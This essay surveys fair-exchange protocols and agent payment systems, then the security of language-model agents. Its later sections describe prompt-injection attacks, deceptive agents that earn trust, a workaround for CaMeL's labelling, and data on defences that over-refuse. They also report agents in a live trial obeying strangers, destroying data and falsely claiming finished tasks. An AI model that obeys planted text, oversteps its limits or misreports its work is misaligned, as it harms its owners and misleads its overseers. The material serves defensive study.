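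Researchers have proved versions of this result under different conditions. Even and Yacobi (1980) showed that a protocol can't meet both requirements if a single message completes the signature and the recipient can't compute even one bit of the signature beforehand. Pagnia and Gärtner (1999) studied exchange in general, on a network where messages can take any length of time. They showed that a fair, deterministic method without a trusted third party could also make computers agree on a value when one of them may crash, which earlier researchers had proved impossible. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when message delays are limited, fair exchange requires some identified participant whom all the others trust in advance.

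Alice and Bob can't decide who goes first by tossing a coin over the network, either. If Alice sees that she is about to lose, she can stop, and Bob then has to settle on a result without her. Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) examined what happens when half the participants may cheat. According to *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021), Cleve showed that in any protocol with m rounds, cheaters can shift the honest side's result by an amount proportional to 1/m. More rounds therefore reduce the advantage but never remove it, and no form of encryption changes this.

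In 2008, Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed that two parties can compute some functions with complete fairness despite Cleve's result. These functions include the comparison in Yao's millionaires' problem, if the range of possible fortunes is limited.

### Signing a little at a time

Even and colleagues avoided the 1980 result by spreading the signature over many messages:

1. Alice prepares 20 pairs of secret numbers and declares that the contract binds her if Bob can produce both numbers from any one pair. Bob does the same for her.
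2. From each of her pairs, Alice sends Bob one number at random, using a method that hides from her which one he received. Bob does likewise.
3. They take turns revealing one bit of every number until they have revealed everything.

To cheat without stopping early, Alice would have to falsify at least one number in each pair. Bob already holds one number from each pair, so he will notice unless she happens to falsify only the number he doesn't hold in all 20 pairs, a chance of about one in a million. If she stops early, she is at most one bit ahead, so Bob can find the missing bits by trial and error with about twice as much work as she needs.

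This is fair only if they have similar computing power. Suppose each still lacks 45 bits when Alice stops. If she can test a billion combinations a second, she needs at most 10 hours. If Bob can test only a million a second, he may need more than a year.

### Escrow

An intermediary can solve the problem by holding both items. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous people who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. Each sends a digital identity card to the intermediary, who forwards the cards once both have arrived.

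The intermediary can be a program. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh (2013) wrote an escrow contract in 42 lines of JavaScript and published it in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*. (This is the Miller who wrote *Robust Composition*.) Suppose Alice wants to buy ten shares from Bob for 100. The contract runs on a machine they both trust:

1. Alice and Bob each give the contract access to one account that it can take their side of the trade from and another where it can put what they receive.
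2. The contract opens two temporary accounts, and tries to move Alice's 100 into one and Bob's ten shares into the other.
3. If both transfers succeed, the contract decides that the trade will go ahead. If either fails, or if Alice or Bob cancels first, it calls the trade off.
4. If the trade goes ahead, the contract sends the money to Bob and the shares to Alice. Otherwise, it returns whatever it holds to the original owner.

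Neither party has to go first, because the contract releases nothing until it has both items. A single decision then controls both transfers. The parties still have to trust whoever runs the machine. If the machine breaks down after step 2, their money and shares may be stuck. Alice can limit her risk by giving the contract access to an account that holds only 100.

### An intermediary who is rarely needed

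Sending every trade through an intermediary can create a bottleneck. Asokan, Schunter and Waidner introduced an alternative in 1997 called optimistic fair exchange, in which the intermediary acts only if something goes wrong. One version for the concert ticket works like this:

1. Alice sends Bob a partial signature on an electronic cheque. He can't cash it, but he can check that the intermediary would be able to complete it.
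2. Bob sends Alice the ticket.
3. Alice sends Bob her full signature. The intermediary never hears about the trade.
4. If Alice doesn't send it, Bob gives the intermediary the partial signature and proof that he sent the ticket. The intermediary completes the signature, so Bob gets paid anyway.

Alice gains nothing by refusing to sign in step 3, so Bob should seldom need step 4. But Alice takes a risk in step 1, because Bob could keep her partial signature for months without telling her whether he will use it, so she needs a way to cancel. The intermediary can accept whichever request arrives first, hers to cancel or his to complete the trade, and stick to that decision. In the protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, either side can force a prompt and fair ending without the other's help.

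### One secret for two payments

Two people can also trade through public ledgers, the shared payment records that many computers maintain for cryptocurrencies. Suppose Alice has coins on ledger A and wants to swap them for Bob's coins on ledger B. A hash-locked swap makes both payments depend on the same secret:

1. Alice picks a long random number and sends Bob its hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the number.
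2. Alice locks her coins on ledger A. Bob can take them within 48 hours if he publishes the number. After that, Alice can take them back.
3. Bob checks her lock, then locks his coins on ledger B with the same hash. Alice can take them within 24 hours if she publishes the number. After that, Bob can take them back.
4. Alice takes Bob's coins, which makes the number public.
5. Bob reads the number on ledger B and uses it to take Alice's coins.

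If Alice never publishes the number, both eventually get their own coins back.

The time limits must differ because Alice is the first to claim coins. If both limits were 24 hours, she could claim Bob's coins in the last minute. By the time he had read the number and sent his own claim, his time would be up, and she could take her own coins back as well. The extra day protects him, but only if he is watching and ledger A processes his claim in time. The swap doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because both sides rely on the ledgers as trusted intermediaries that work fast enough.

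Alice also gets a free option, because she can wait almost 24 hours before deciding whether to complete the swap, while Bob's coins stay locked. Suppose each side's coins are worth 100 at the start, and Bob's are then equally likely to rise to 110 or fall to 90. Alice completes the swap only if they rise, so she gains 10 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. This option is worth 5 to her on average, at Bob's expense. Slides by Agoric, a company that develops smart contracts, raise a similar objection to locking accounts at two banks for a transfer, because the last participant to commit gets an option without paying for it.

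### Deposits as hostages

A deposit can remove the gain from cheating, even though the two halves of the trade still happen at different times. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared such arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. He considered a supplier who has to invest in equipment useful only for one buyer's order and would lose the investment if the buyer cancelled. A buyer who hands over something he will forfeit by cancelling has to take the supplier's loss into account.

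Suppose Alice has paid Bob in advance for a job that would cost him 80 to do. He would save 80 by not doing it. But if he has left a deposit of 90 that he forfeits by not delivering, cheating leaves him 10 worse off than doing the job. He should therefore do the job even if he cares only about money and will never deal with Alice again.

This assumes that someone can tell whether Bob delivered. Let d be the chance that he loses the deposit if he doesn't deliver, and e the chance that he loses it by mistake if he does. Not delivering is worth 80 − 90d to him on average, and delivering is worth −90e. He does better by delivering when

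90(d − e) > 80,

so d − e must be more than 8/9, or about 89 percentage points. If honest sellers lose their deposits 5% of the time, the judge has to catch about 94% of dishonest ones. Doubling the deposit to 180 lowers that figure to just under 50%. But an honest Bob would then lose 9 per job on average through mistakes, instead of 4.50, and would probably charge more or refuse the work.

The judge must also consider that Alice may lie. If a forfeited deposit goes to her, she can gain 90 by denying that Bob delivered. In Williamson's example of a similar danger, a king must give up one of two daughters, whom he loves equally, as a hostage. He should offer the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Bob can similarly offer a deposit that goes to nobody if he forfeits it. Alice then can't gain the deposit by lying, but she also gets no compensation if Bob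 does cheat her.

### Deciding whether the seller delivered

Tokens are easy to escrow because the ledger that records who owns them also shows whether a transfer took place. Whoever judges a dispute over a parcel may have a tracking number, which shows that something arrived but not what was in the box. Services leave even less to inspect, and a buyer who gets a refund can't give back an hour of a plumber's time.

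Advice is especially difficult to trade. Even and colleagues considered only secrets that the recipient can recognise as genuine on receipt, such as a signature on a known document. They argued that getting an item "means nothing" if the recipient can't recognise it. Alice can see that investment advice has arrived, but she may need years to find out whether it was good. She would also keep what she had learned even if the trade were cancelled and her money returned. An escrow program could hold her payment until she approves the advice, but that would give her a reason to withhold approval. If the program paid Bob as soon as the advice arrived, he could send nonsense.

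The parties can sometimes agree on a test in advance. A programmer's payment might depend on whether the code passes certain checks, though code can pass and still have flaws nobody thought to test for. Otherwise, the parties need an evaluator they both trust, who will charge a fee.

### How AI agents record consent

A shopping agent adds another question to the exchange problem, because the seller needs to know that the agent's principal agreed to the purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to provide evidence of this, and released a second version in April 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how it works. If Alice is present for the purchase, the steps are roughly these:

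1. Alice's agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs the final offer.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, shows Alice the purchase and asks for her approval.
3. Her approval produces two signed mandates. One proves to the merchant that she authorised the purchase, and the other proves to the payment companies that she authorised the payment.
4. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer, so nobody can use her payment approval for a different cart.
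5. The payment companies check the mandates and process the payment, and Alice's agent gets signed receipts.

The second version also lets the agent buy things while Alice is away. She first signs open mandates that contain her limits, such as two tickets for at most 150, and her agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates itself. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within her limits.

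AP2 therefore makes it hard for Alice to deny a purchase she approved, or for a merchant to change the price afterwards, but it doesn't hold her money until the ticket arrives. A mandate can also be valid without reflecting what she wanted, because the signature doesn't cover the product descriptions and messages that led her agent to choose that cart. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated these on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine.

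### How the money moves

x402, launched in May 2025, handles payment itself. When an agent requests data or a service, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and an intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment and sends it to a blockchain.

AI agents and other programs already use x402 widely, but mostly for tiny payments. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in x402's first seven months, or about 24 cents each on average. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites x402's own later figure of over 75 million transactions in 30 days. With so little at stake in each payment, the risk threshold described earlier allows a fairly high chance of being cheated.

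x402 doesn't solve the exchange problem. Li and colleagues point out that the provider does the work before the payment is final, so the buyer may never pay for it. But the buyer pays before receiving the result, so the provider can take the money and withhold it.

Jiang and colleagues studied x402, AP2 and two other protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. They found 40 previously unreported inconsistencies. In one x402 test, a buyer received the service and then withdrew the money before the seller could collect it. The researchers propose reserving the buyer's money before delivery to prevent this. Under the Machine Payments Protocol, a server accepted a payment but failed to deliver, and the buyer's agent paid again when it retried. For this problem, they propose recording that the buyer is still owed a delivery.

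These findings concern what the protocols allow, and particular software may include extra checks. Jiang and colleagues tested the 13 new x402 findings on three implementations and reproduced five on all three. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports 11 vulnerabilities from a separate audit of three software packages and four live services.

### Escrow for agents

Some agent payments already go through escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which a client can use x402 to pay into a shared escrow contract. The contract later pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, a different system with the same initials, handles checkout and leaves payments and refunds to an ordinary payment processor.

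*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes an escrow for larger purchases that people often cancel, such as hotel rooms. The buyer's money goes into a contract on a blockchain. An operator pays the money to the seller after the seller's booking system confirms the purchase, or returns it to the buyer if the purchase falls through. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after a deadline.

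The deadlines must be set as carefully as in a hash-locked swap. Suppose Alice can reclaim her money at 18:00, and a payment to the hotel may take ten minutes to become final. If the hotel confirms her room at 17:58, she may be able to take back the money and keep the room. The hotel should therefore confirm by 17:50, and it must hold the room for her until then. The proposed contract does not pay for a booking recorded after the agreed deadline.

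The operator can't send the money wherever it likes, but it can pay the seller too early, because payment depends on a receipt signed by software that the operator runs. As Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, the receipt shows only that the software reported a booking, not that the hotel made one. Buyers get a period in which to challenge the payment or seek a refund. The company behind the proposal plans to run such a service and had published no measurements of a working system by August 2026.

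Li and colleagues' A402 uses trusted hardware instead. The provider receives an incomplete payment signature that only a secret number can complete. Anyone who sees both the incomplete and the completed signature can work out that number, so collecting the payment reveals the secret, much as in a hash-locked swap. The hardware ensures that the provider can collect only after running the requested service and delivering the result. A prototype responded in about 350 milliseconds. The design assumes that nobody can break into the hardware, and it does not cover side channels.

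A402 can confirm that the agreed program ran, but a program can run correctly and still give Alice bad advice. *RAILS* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the better-known protocols. AP2 shows that an agent had authority to buy and x402 moves the money, but neither determines whether the seller did what was promised. *RAILS* proposes checking this in a separate step between authorization and payment. That step still requires evidence of delivery and a standard for judging what was delivered, and a standard for advice may be hard to write down.

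## What happens when language-model agents trust each other by default?

Escrow and payment mandates limit what an agent can hand over, but they don't stop a partner from misleading it. Language-model agents are easy to mislead because they process their instructions and their partners' messages as one piece of text.

### Orders inside ordinary messages

An ordinary program usually keeps its instructions separate from its data. Bart's sorting program treats any numbers in Lisa's list as data to sort. A language model instead receives a single stream of text that contains its principal's instructions, messages from other agents, and any documents it has looked up. It has to infer from wording and context which parts to follow.

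Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker sends the text straight to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in something the agent will read, such as a web page. An agent that obeys planted text is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

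Messages between agents raise the same problem, and it is harder to avoid there. Suppose a hotel's agent sends Alice's travel agent a message containing a fact (the room costs 120), a request (for the guests' names) and a quotation (a review by an earlier guest). Alice's agent should note the price, answer the request and read the review without following any instructions in it, such as an order to forward Alice's bank details. A rule to ignore all instructions from outsiders would block that order, but it would also stop Alice's agent from giving the hotel the guests' names, so the agent couldn't book the room.

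The hotel's agent may also have been fooled by the order and repeated it in its own words. Alice's agent would then receive it as a request from a partner that has behaved well so far. *The Dark Side of LLMs* reports that all the models tested accepted harmful requests from a peer agent, even though some of them had refused those requests in other forms.

### Telling an agent to trust its partner

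In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that trust their partners more also reveal more. They wrote 19 scenarios: six in a company, seven on a deep-sea expedition and six in a colony on Mars. In each, one agent (the custodian) controls something sensitive, such as a warehouse password, and at least one other agent (the seeker) wants it or needs help that might involve it.

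The researchers ran 1,488 conversations at three trust levels, low (0.1), default (0.5) and high (0.9). In the published scenarios, they set low trust by writing in the custodian's instructions that it doesn't trust the seeker at all, and high trust by writing that it trusts him very much.

Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the custodian reveals more than the task requires. A manager planning a budget, for example, needs the team's total pay but not each person's salary. The strictest version counts any sensitive detail.

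| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, secret split | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, secret split | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% |

All four models revealed more at higher trust, and the small Llama model changed most. These figures come from AgentScope, a software framework for running several agents together. Rates also depended on the framework. At low trust, DeepSeek's rate was 12% in AgentScope but 38% in AutoGen, a gap of 26 percentage points, which is as large as the average effect of raising DeepSeek's trust from low to high.

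Xu and colleagues tried two defences. One split the secret among several custodians, so that no single custodian could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that checked each reply and could shorten or block it. Both reduced over-exposure at high trust, but the rate stayed above one in three. Splitting the secret made the low-trust results worse, because the strict measure counted the custodians' extra messages to each other as slight exposure.

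### Is a sentence in a prompt the same as trust?

According to the paper's description of the set-up, a higher trust level also loosened the custodian's rules for refusing requests and allowed it to give more detail. Some of the increase in over-exposure was therefore built into the experiment's design.

The low-trust instructions sometimes also give a reason for distrust. In one Mars scenario, the seeker has misused medical supplies before, so a custodian that is careful with him is responding sensibly to evidence about his conduct.

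Some of the disclosures were also probably not mistakes. In one company scenario, the warehouse is on fire and the custodian can't move the gold alone. An employee asks for the password so that he can help. In AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never revealed it at the low trust level and always did at the two higher levels. Giving the password to a trusted employee during a fire may be the right decision, but the strict measure counts it as a leak.

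The other half of the claimed paradox, that trust helps agents complete their tasks, has little support. The paper's success rates for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its over-exposure rates, and the graph it cites for them plots over-exposure. In many scenarios the seeker's task is to get the secret, so success and leakage are the same event. The samples are also small, with about four conversations for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework.

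Trust between deployed agents can also take the form of permissions that a developer grants, the absence of any check between a message and the action it asks for, or the way a model treats peers it has been told nothing about. The experiment tests none of these directly, since the researchers switched off tools, network access and memory. It is better evidence about the practice of instructing an agent to trust its colleagues. The default trust level is probably the closest to giving no such instruction, and at that level the four models revealed too much in 22% to 42% of conversations.

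The models are no longer new. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and the paper doesn't specify a GPT version, citing only OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

### The price of suspicion

Developers could guard against misplaced trust by making agents suspicious, but suspicious agents may also refuse reasonable requests. Peigné and colleagues measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and an engineer called Deng, who controlled a robot. Once the agents had started a normal research task, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious instruction intended to make the laboratory explode. The attack succeeded only if the agents passed the instruction along until one of them ran the dangerous procedure on the robot.

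The agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter that looks for known malicious wording could miss it after the first step.

The researchers compared four defences, none of which mentioned explosions:

- Passive instructions told each agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told it to work against their spread.
- A passive "vaccine" gave it a false memory of refusing a malicious request.
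- An active vaccine gave it a false memory of refusing one and warning its colleagues.

For each defence and model, they ran 36 simulations and counted how many ended without an explosion. In a separate test, they sent agents requests that were unusual but harmless, and counted how many the agents carried out. These are the averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | No explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
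|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but its agents much less helpful. The vaccines did not reduce helpfulness on this measure, so the "tax" in the paper's title seems to depend on the defence. This may be because an example of a refusal helps a model recognise a malicious request, while a general warning makes it more cautious with anything unusual.

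Results for individual models vary more. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. With the passive vaccine, it prevented every explosion and still accepted 92%. GPT-4o mini got no safer with the passive vaccine, and GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe with either kind of instruction. Even preventing every explosion in 36 runs shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 8%.

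Whether suspicion is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 unusual requests, one of which is an attack, and the harmless ones are equally valuable. On the average figures, active instructions lose about 264 harmless requests to refusals and lower the chance of an explosion by 11 percentage points. They are worthwhile only if an explosion would do more harm than losing about 2,400 harmless requests. A laboratory should probably accept that trade-off, but a team of agents that plans holidays might not. This is a rough calculation, since the two tests measured different things.

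Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple attacks and only one setting. The models they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, all date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### One agent that never changes its mind

An agent can also mislead a group just by repeating a wrong answer. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which was published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it hears from.

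Suppose Bart's agent always insists that answer A is correct, while Alice's and Carol's agents start out certain that it is wrong. In each round, these two keep half of their current belief and take the other half from the average of what they hear. If x is their belief in A, each hears (1 + x)/2 on average, so

new x = x/2 + (1 + x)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75x.

Starting from 0, x rises to 25%, 44% and 58% in the first three rounds, reaches 94% after ten, and keeps approaching 100%. The calculation is the same whether or not A is true.

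Now suppose Alice's and Carol's agents also give a weight of 20% to their original belief that A is wrong. The rule becomes

new x = 0.8(0.25 + 0.75x) = 0.2 + 0.6x,

and x settles at 50%. With five honest agents instead of two, it settles at 29%, because each of them hears more honest voices. But if Bart's agent is the coordinator and the others hear only from it, the rule is new x = 0.4 + 0.4x, and x settles at 67% however many honest agents there are. Many agent systems have this shape, with one agent directing the rest.

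Abedini and colleagues then tested the mathematical model on language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one agent in each group was told to defend a wrong answer. The agents did not know the model's equations, but when the researchers fitted the model to the first seven rounds of a discussion, it explained between 77% and 97% of the variation in beliefs over the last three rounds, depending on the language model and the type of question.

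To measure the damage, they took the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker and counted how often an agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. Averaged over six language models, this happened 65% of the time when the attacker was the coordinator, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% when the attacker could speak only to an honest coordinator. The model predicts this order.

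Greater stubbornness protects honest agents but also makes them harder to correct. If A had been the right answer in the example, Alice's and Carol's agents would have ended up only half convinced of it, because each kept a 20% weight on its original belief.

### Trust that an attacker can earn

As an alternative, Abedini and colleagues let the system's owner score each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers. The owner then attached the scores to the agents' messages and told the recipients to follow the high scorers, even when the majority disagreed. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%.

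An attacker can exploit this defence by answering the warm-up questions correctly. It earns a high trust score, and the other agents then have instructions to follow it. The attacker's success rate rose to 83% with GPT-5 mini, and from 9% without any defence to 95% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Rechecking the agents on a random fifth of the later questions lowered these rates to 35% and 15%. For three of the five models tested, that was still worse than using no trust scores.

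The test assumes that the attacker knows which questions are the warm-up, which the researchers describe as a worst case. But even outside this test, a good record can be worse than no record if a dishonest agent can easily earn one and its partners then stop checking.

### Shopping among strangers

In the laboratory and discussion experiments, the agents were supposed to be on the same side. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with different interests. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. All the customers and businesses were invented.

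Agents that could talk to each other found good deals. When the customers' agents were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search they did worse, though most of the leading models still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by claiming false awards, inventing happy customers, spreading fear about competitors or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable to the strongest injection. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the cheating business, and the small models were also swayed by false awards and invented reviews.

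Newer models therefore seem better at recognising crude attacks, but every model still strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims well, chose the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller dealing with such an agent doesn't need to lie, because it gains more from replying quickly than from offering a better price. The customer may then pay too much even if every message is honest and every payment is authorised.

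More choice often reduced the benefit to customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

### From attack rates to losses

Alice can't work out how much she is likely to lose from these percentages alone. The researchers supplied the attacker in every attack experiment, so the rates measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it. The risk of harm p in the earlier threshold also depends on how often somebody tries. If one message in 10,000 is hostile and 20% of hostile messages succeed, an agent that handles 50,000 messages a year will suffer about one successful attack in that time. That may be acceptable for an agent that can spend $20, but not for one that controls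 a company's accounts. Attackers are also likely to send more hostile messages as agents gain access to more money.

None of the simulated agents held a real person's money or secrets. The experiments also predate the leading models of autumn 2026. The most recent experiment, by Abedini and colleagues, used models available in March 2026. It suggests that models that resist crude injection may still give in to another agent that keeps insisting on a wrong answer.

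*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a trial closer to real use. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with language-model agents in a live laboratory environment, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could store files and run commands on a computer. Limiting what those commands can reach is a separate defence.

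The paper presents eleven case studies, which show what can go wrong but not how often. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the system. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The paper also describes several of the researchers' failed attempts.

In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not. An owner who relies on such reports may not discover a loss until long after it happens, and could easily mistake the agent's record for a good one.

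## Do access limits from computer systems work for language-model agents?

Anyone who could persuade the agents in the two-week laboratory trial could use their email accounts and command lines. Access limits restrict the damage that can follow when someone misleads the model, on the assumption that someone eventually will.

Capabilities depend on a program being unable to make up a reference it was never given. This still works for language-model agents, as long as the references stay outside the model. A model only produces text. It can write a request to pay a hotel 280, but an ordinary program has to carry out the payment and can refuse any request that no capability covers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such a program, which is about 160 lines of Python and makes its decisions without consulting a model. Even an attacker who completely controls the agent can use only the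 access the agent has at that moment.

Two other assumptions are less reliable for language-model agents. In Miller's examples, Alice's own code decides when to use her references, and a message from Bob doesn't rewrite that code. A language model's decisions depend on everything it reads, so Bob may be able to talk it into misusing a reference that it rightly holds. The second assumption is that somebody knows what access to hand over. Solitaire gets a file when the player picks one, but when Alice asks an agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon, nobody has picked a hotel, a website or a price. *CAPMAS* (2026) proposes access tokens that each agent can narrow but not widen before passing them on, and points out that such tokens don't determine which access a request in plain language requires.

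### CaMeL: planning before reading

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. The name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning, but CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels attached to data rather than references that grant access.

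Suppose Alice asks her agent to find the latest invoice from her hotel and pay it. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads Alice's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs this plan and fetches the email.
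3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Values calculated from it get the same labels.
5. Before each tool call, a checker compares the labels with a security policy, which might allow payments only to accounts Alice has saved.

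If the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward Alice's inbox, the agent won't follow it, because the plan has no forwarding step and the email can't add one. But the planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The agent would then pay the attacker, unless the checker detected that the number came from an email and blocked the payment.

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo consists of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, into which testers plant hostile text.

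The share of tasks an agent can complete under CaMeL depends heavily on the model and the type of task. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL's completion rate ranged from 62.5% on banking tasks to 81.4% on office tasks, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half of the tasks in three areas and 1.4% of the travel tasks.

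Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed half as many of the banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Without the checks, an attacker can't add steps to the plan but can still change who gets the money.

CaMeL's labelling also has gaps. If a program sends an email only when Alice's balance is high, CaMeL blocks it because the decision to send depends on a secret. But a program can get round this by setting a public flag to "rich", then changing it to "not rich" in a step that the interpreter skips when the balance is high. When that step is skipped, the flag never gets a secret label, so a later email that depends on the flag goes out. A loop outside the labelled part of the system can also leak secrets, because it reruns blocked programs. Whether the checker blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so repeated attempts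 could leak a whole card number.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language without these gaps and used Lean to check their security proofs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that planning first also fails when the steps to follow are in the untrusted text. If Alice tells her agent to follow the check-in instructions in the hotel's email, the planning model can't write the plan without reading them, and reading them lets the email's author decide what the plan says.

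Connecting several protected agents creates another weakness. CaMeL treats its user's request as trusted, but when one agent calls another, the first agent is the second one's user. Text that the first agent handled as untrusted data can end up in its message to the second agent, whose planning model then treats it as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, where a planted instruction made the last agent send private records to an outsider.

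Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with the remedy. The remedy lowered task success, but only modestly for the strongest models. A benchmark can miss a lot, since an attack designed for this weakness did succeed against the setup that let through only 0.2% of the benchmark's attacks.

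### AgentCap: permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets the model read untrusted text and change its plan as it goes, but checks every tool call. The agent submits each call with its details and a declared purpose. A policy engine, an ordinary program that follows rules written in advance, decides whether to allow the call. If the engine allows it, it signs a capability that is valid for one agent in one session, covers a particular action and resource, and has a time limit and a budget. A gateway checks the capability before passing the call to the tool. In one example policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

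The policy can also protect particular details of a call. If it protects the recipient of a payment, for example, AgentCap rejects any recipient that appears only in untrusted text. The policy can also stop an agent from holding two capabilities that are dangerous together, such as reading private records and sending messages outside the company.

An agent can delegate its capability to another agent in the same session. The new capability must cover the same action and resource as the one it came from, and it can't have a larger budget or a longer lifetime. It must also allow fewer further delegations, so every chain of delegation eventually ends.

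Suppose Alice asks her travel agent for a hotel room costing at most 300, and it gives the job to a booking agent. AgentCap's budget counts calls, not money, so Alice also needs a ceiling of 300 on each payment. The delegation might then go as follows:

1. The policy engine gives the travel agent a capability to make one hotel payment in the next ten minutes, which it may delegate once.
2. The travel agent signs a narrower capability for the booking agent, which allows one payment in the next five minutes and no further delegation.
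3. The booking agent finds a room for 280 and presents its capability with the payment request.
4. The gateway follows the chain back to the policy engine. It checks each signature and limit, and whether anyone has revoked either capability.
5. The payment goes through, and the booking agent has no calls left.

The booking agent might also have tried one of these:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay the hotel 340 | Refused, because it exceeds the ceiling |
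| Pay 280 to an account mentioned only in a guest's review | Refused, because the recipient has no trusted source |
| Pay the hotel 280 after six minutes | Refused, because the capability has expired |
| Delegate the payment to a third agent | Refused, because the capability allows no further delegation |
| Pay the hotel 280 after someone revokes the travel agent's capability | Refused, because the chain is no longer valid |
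| Pay 280 for the room, then 20 for breakfast | The first payment goes through, but the second exceeds the budget of one call |

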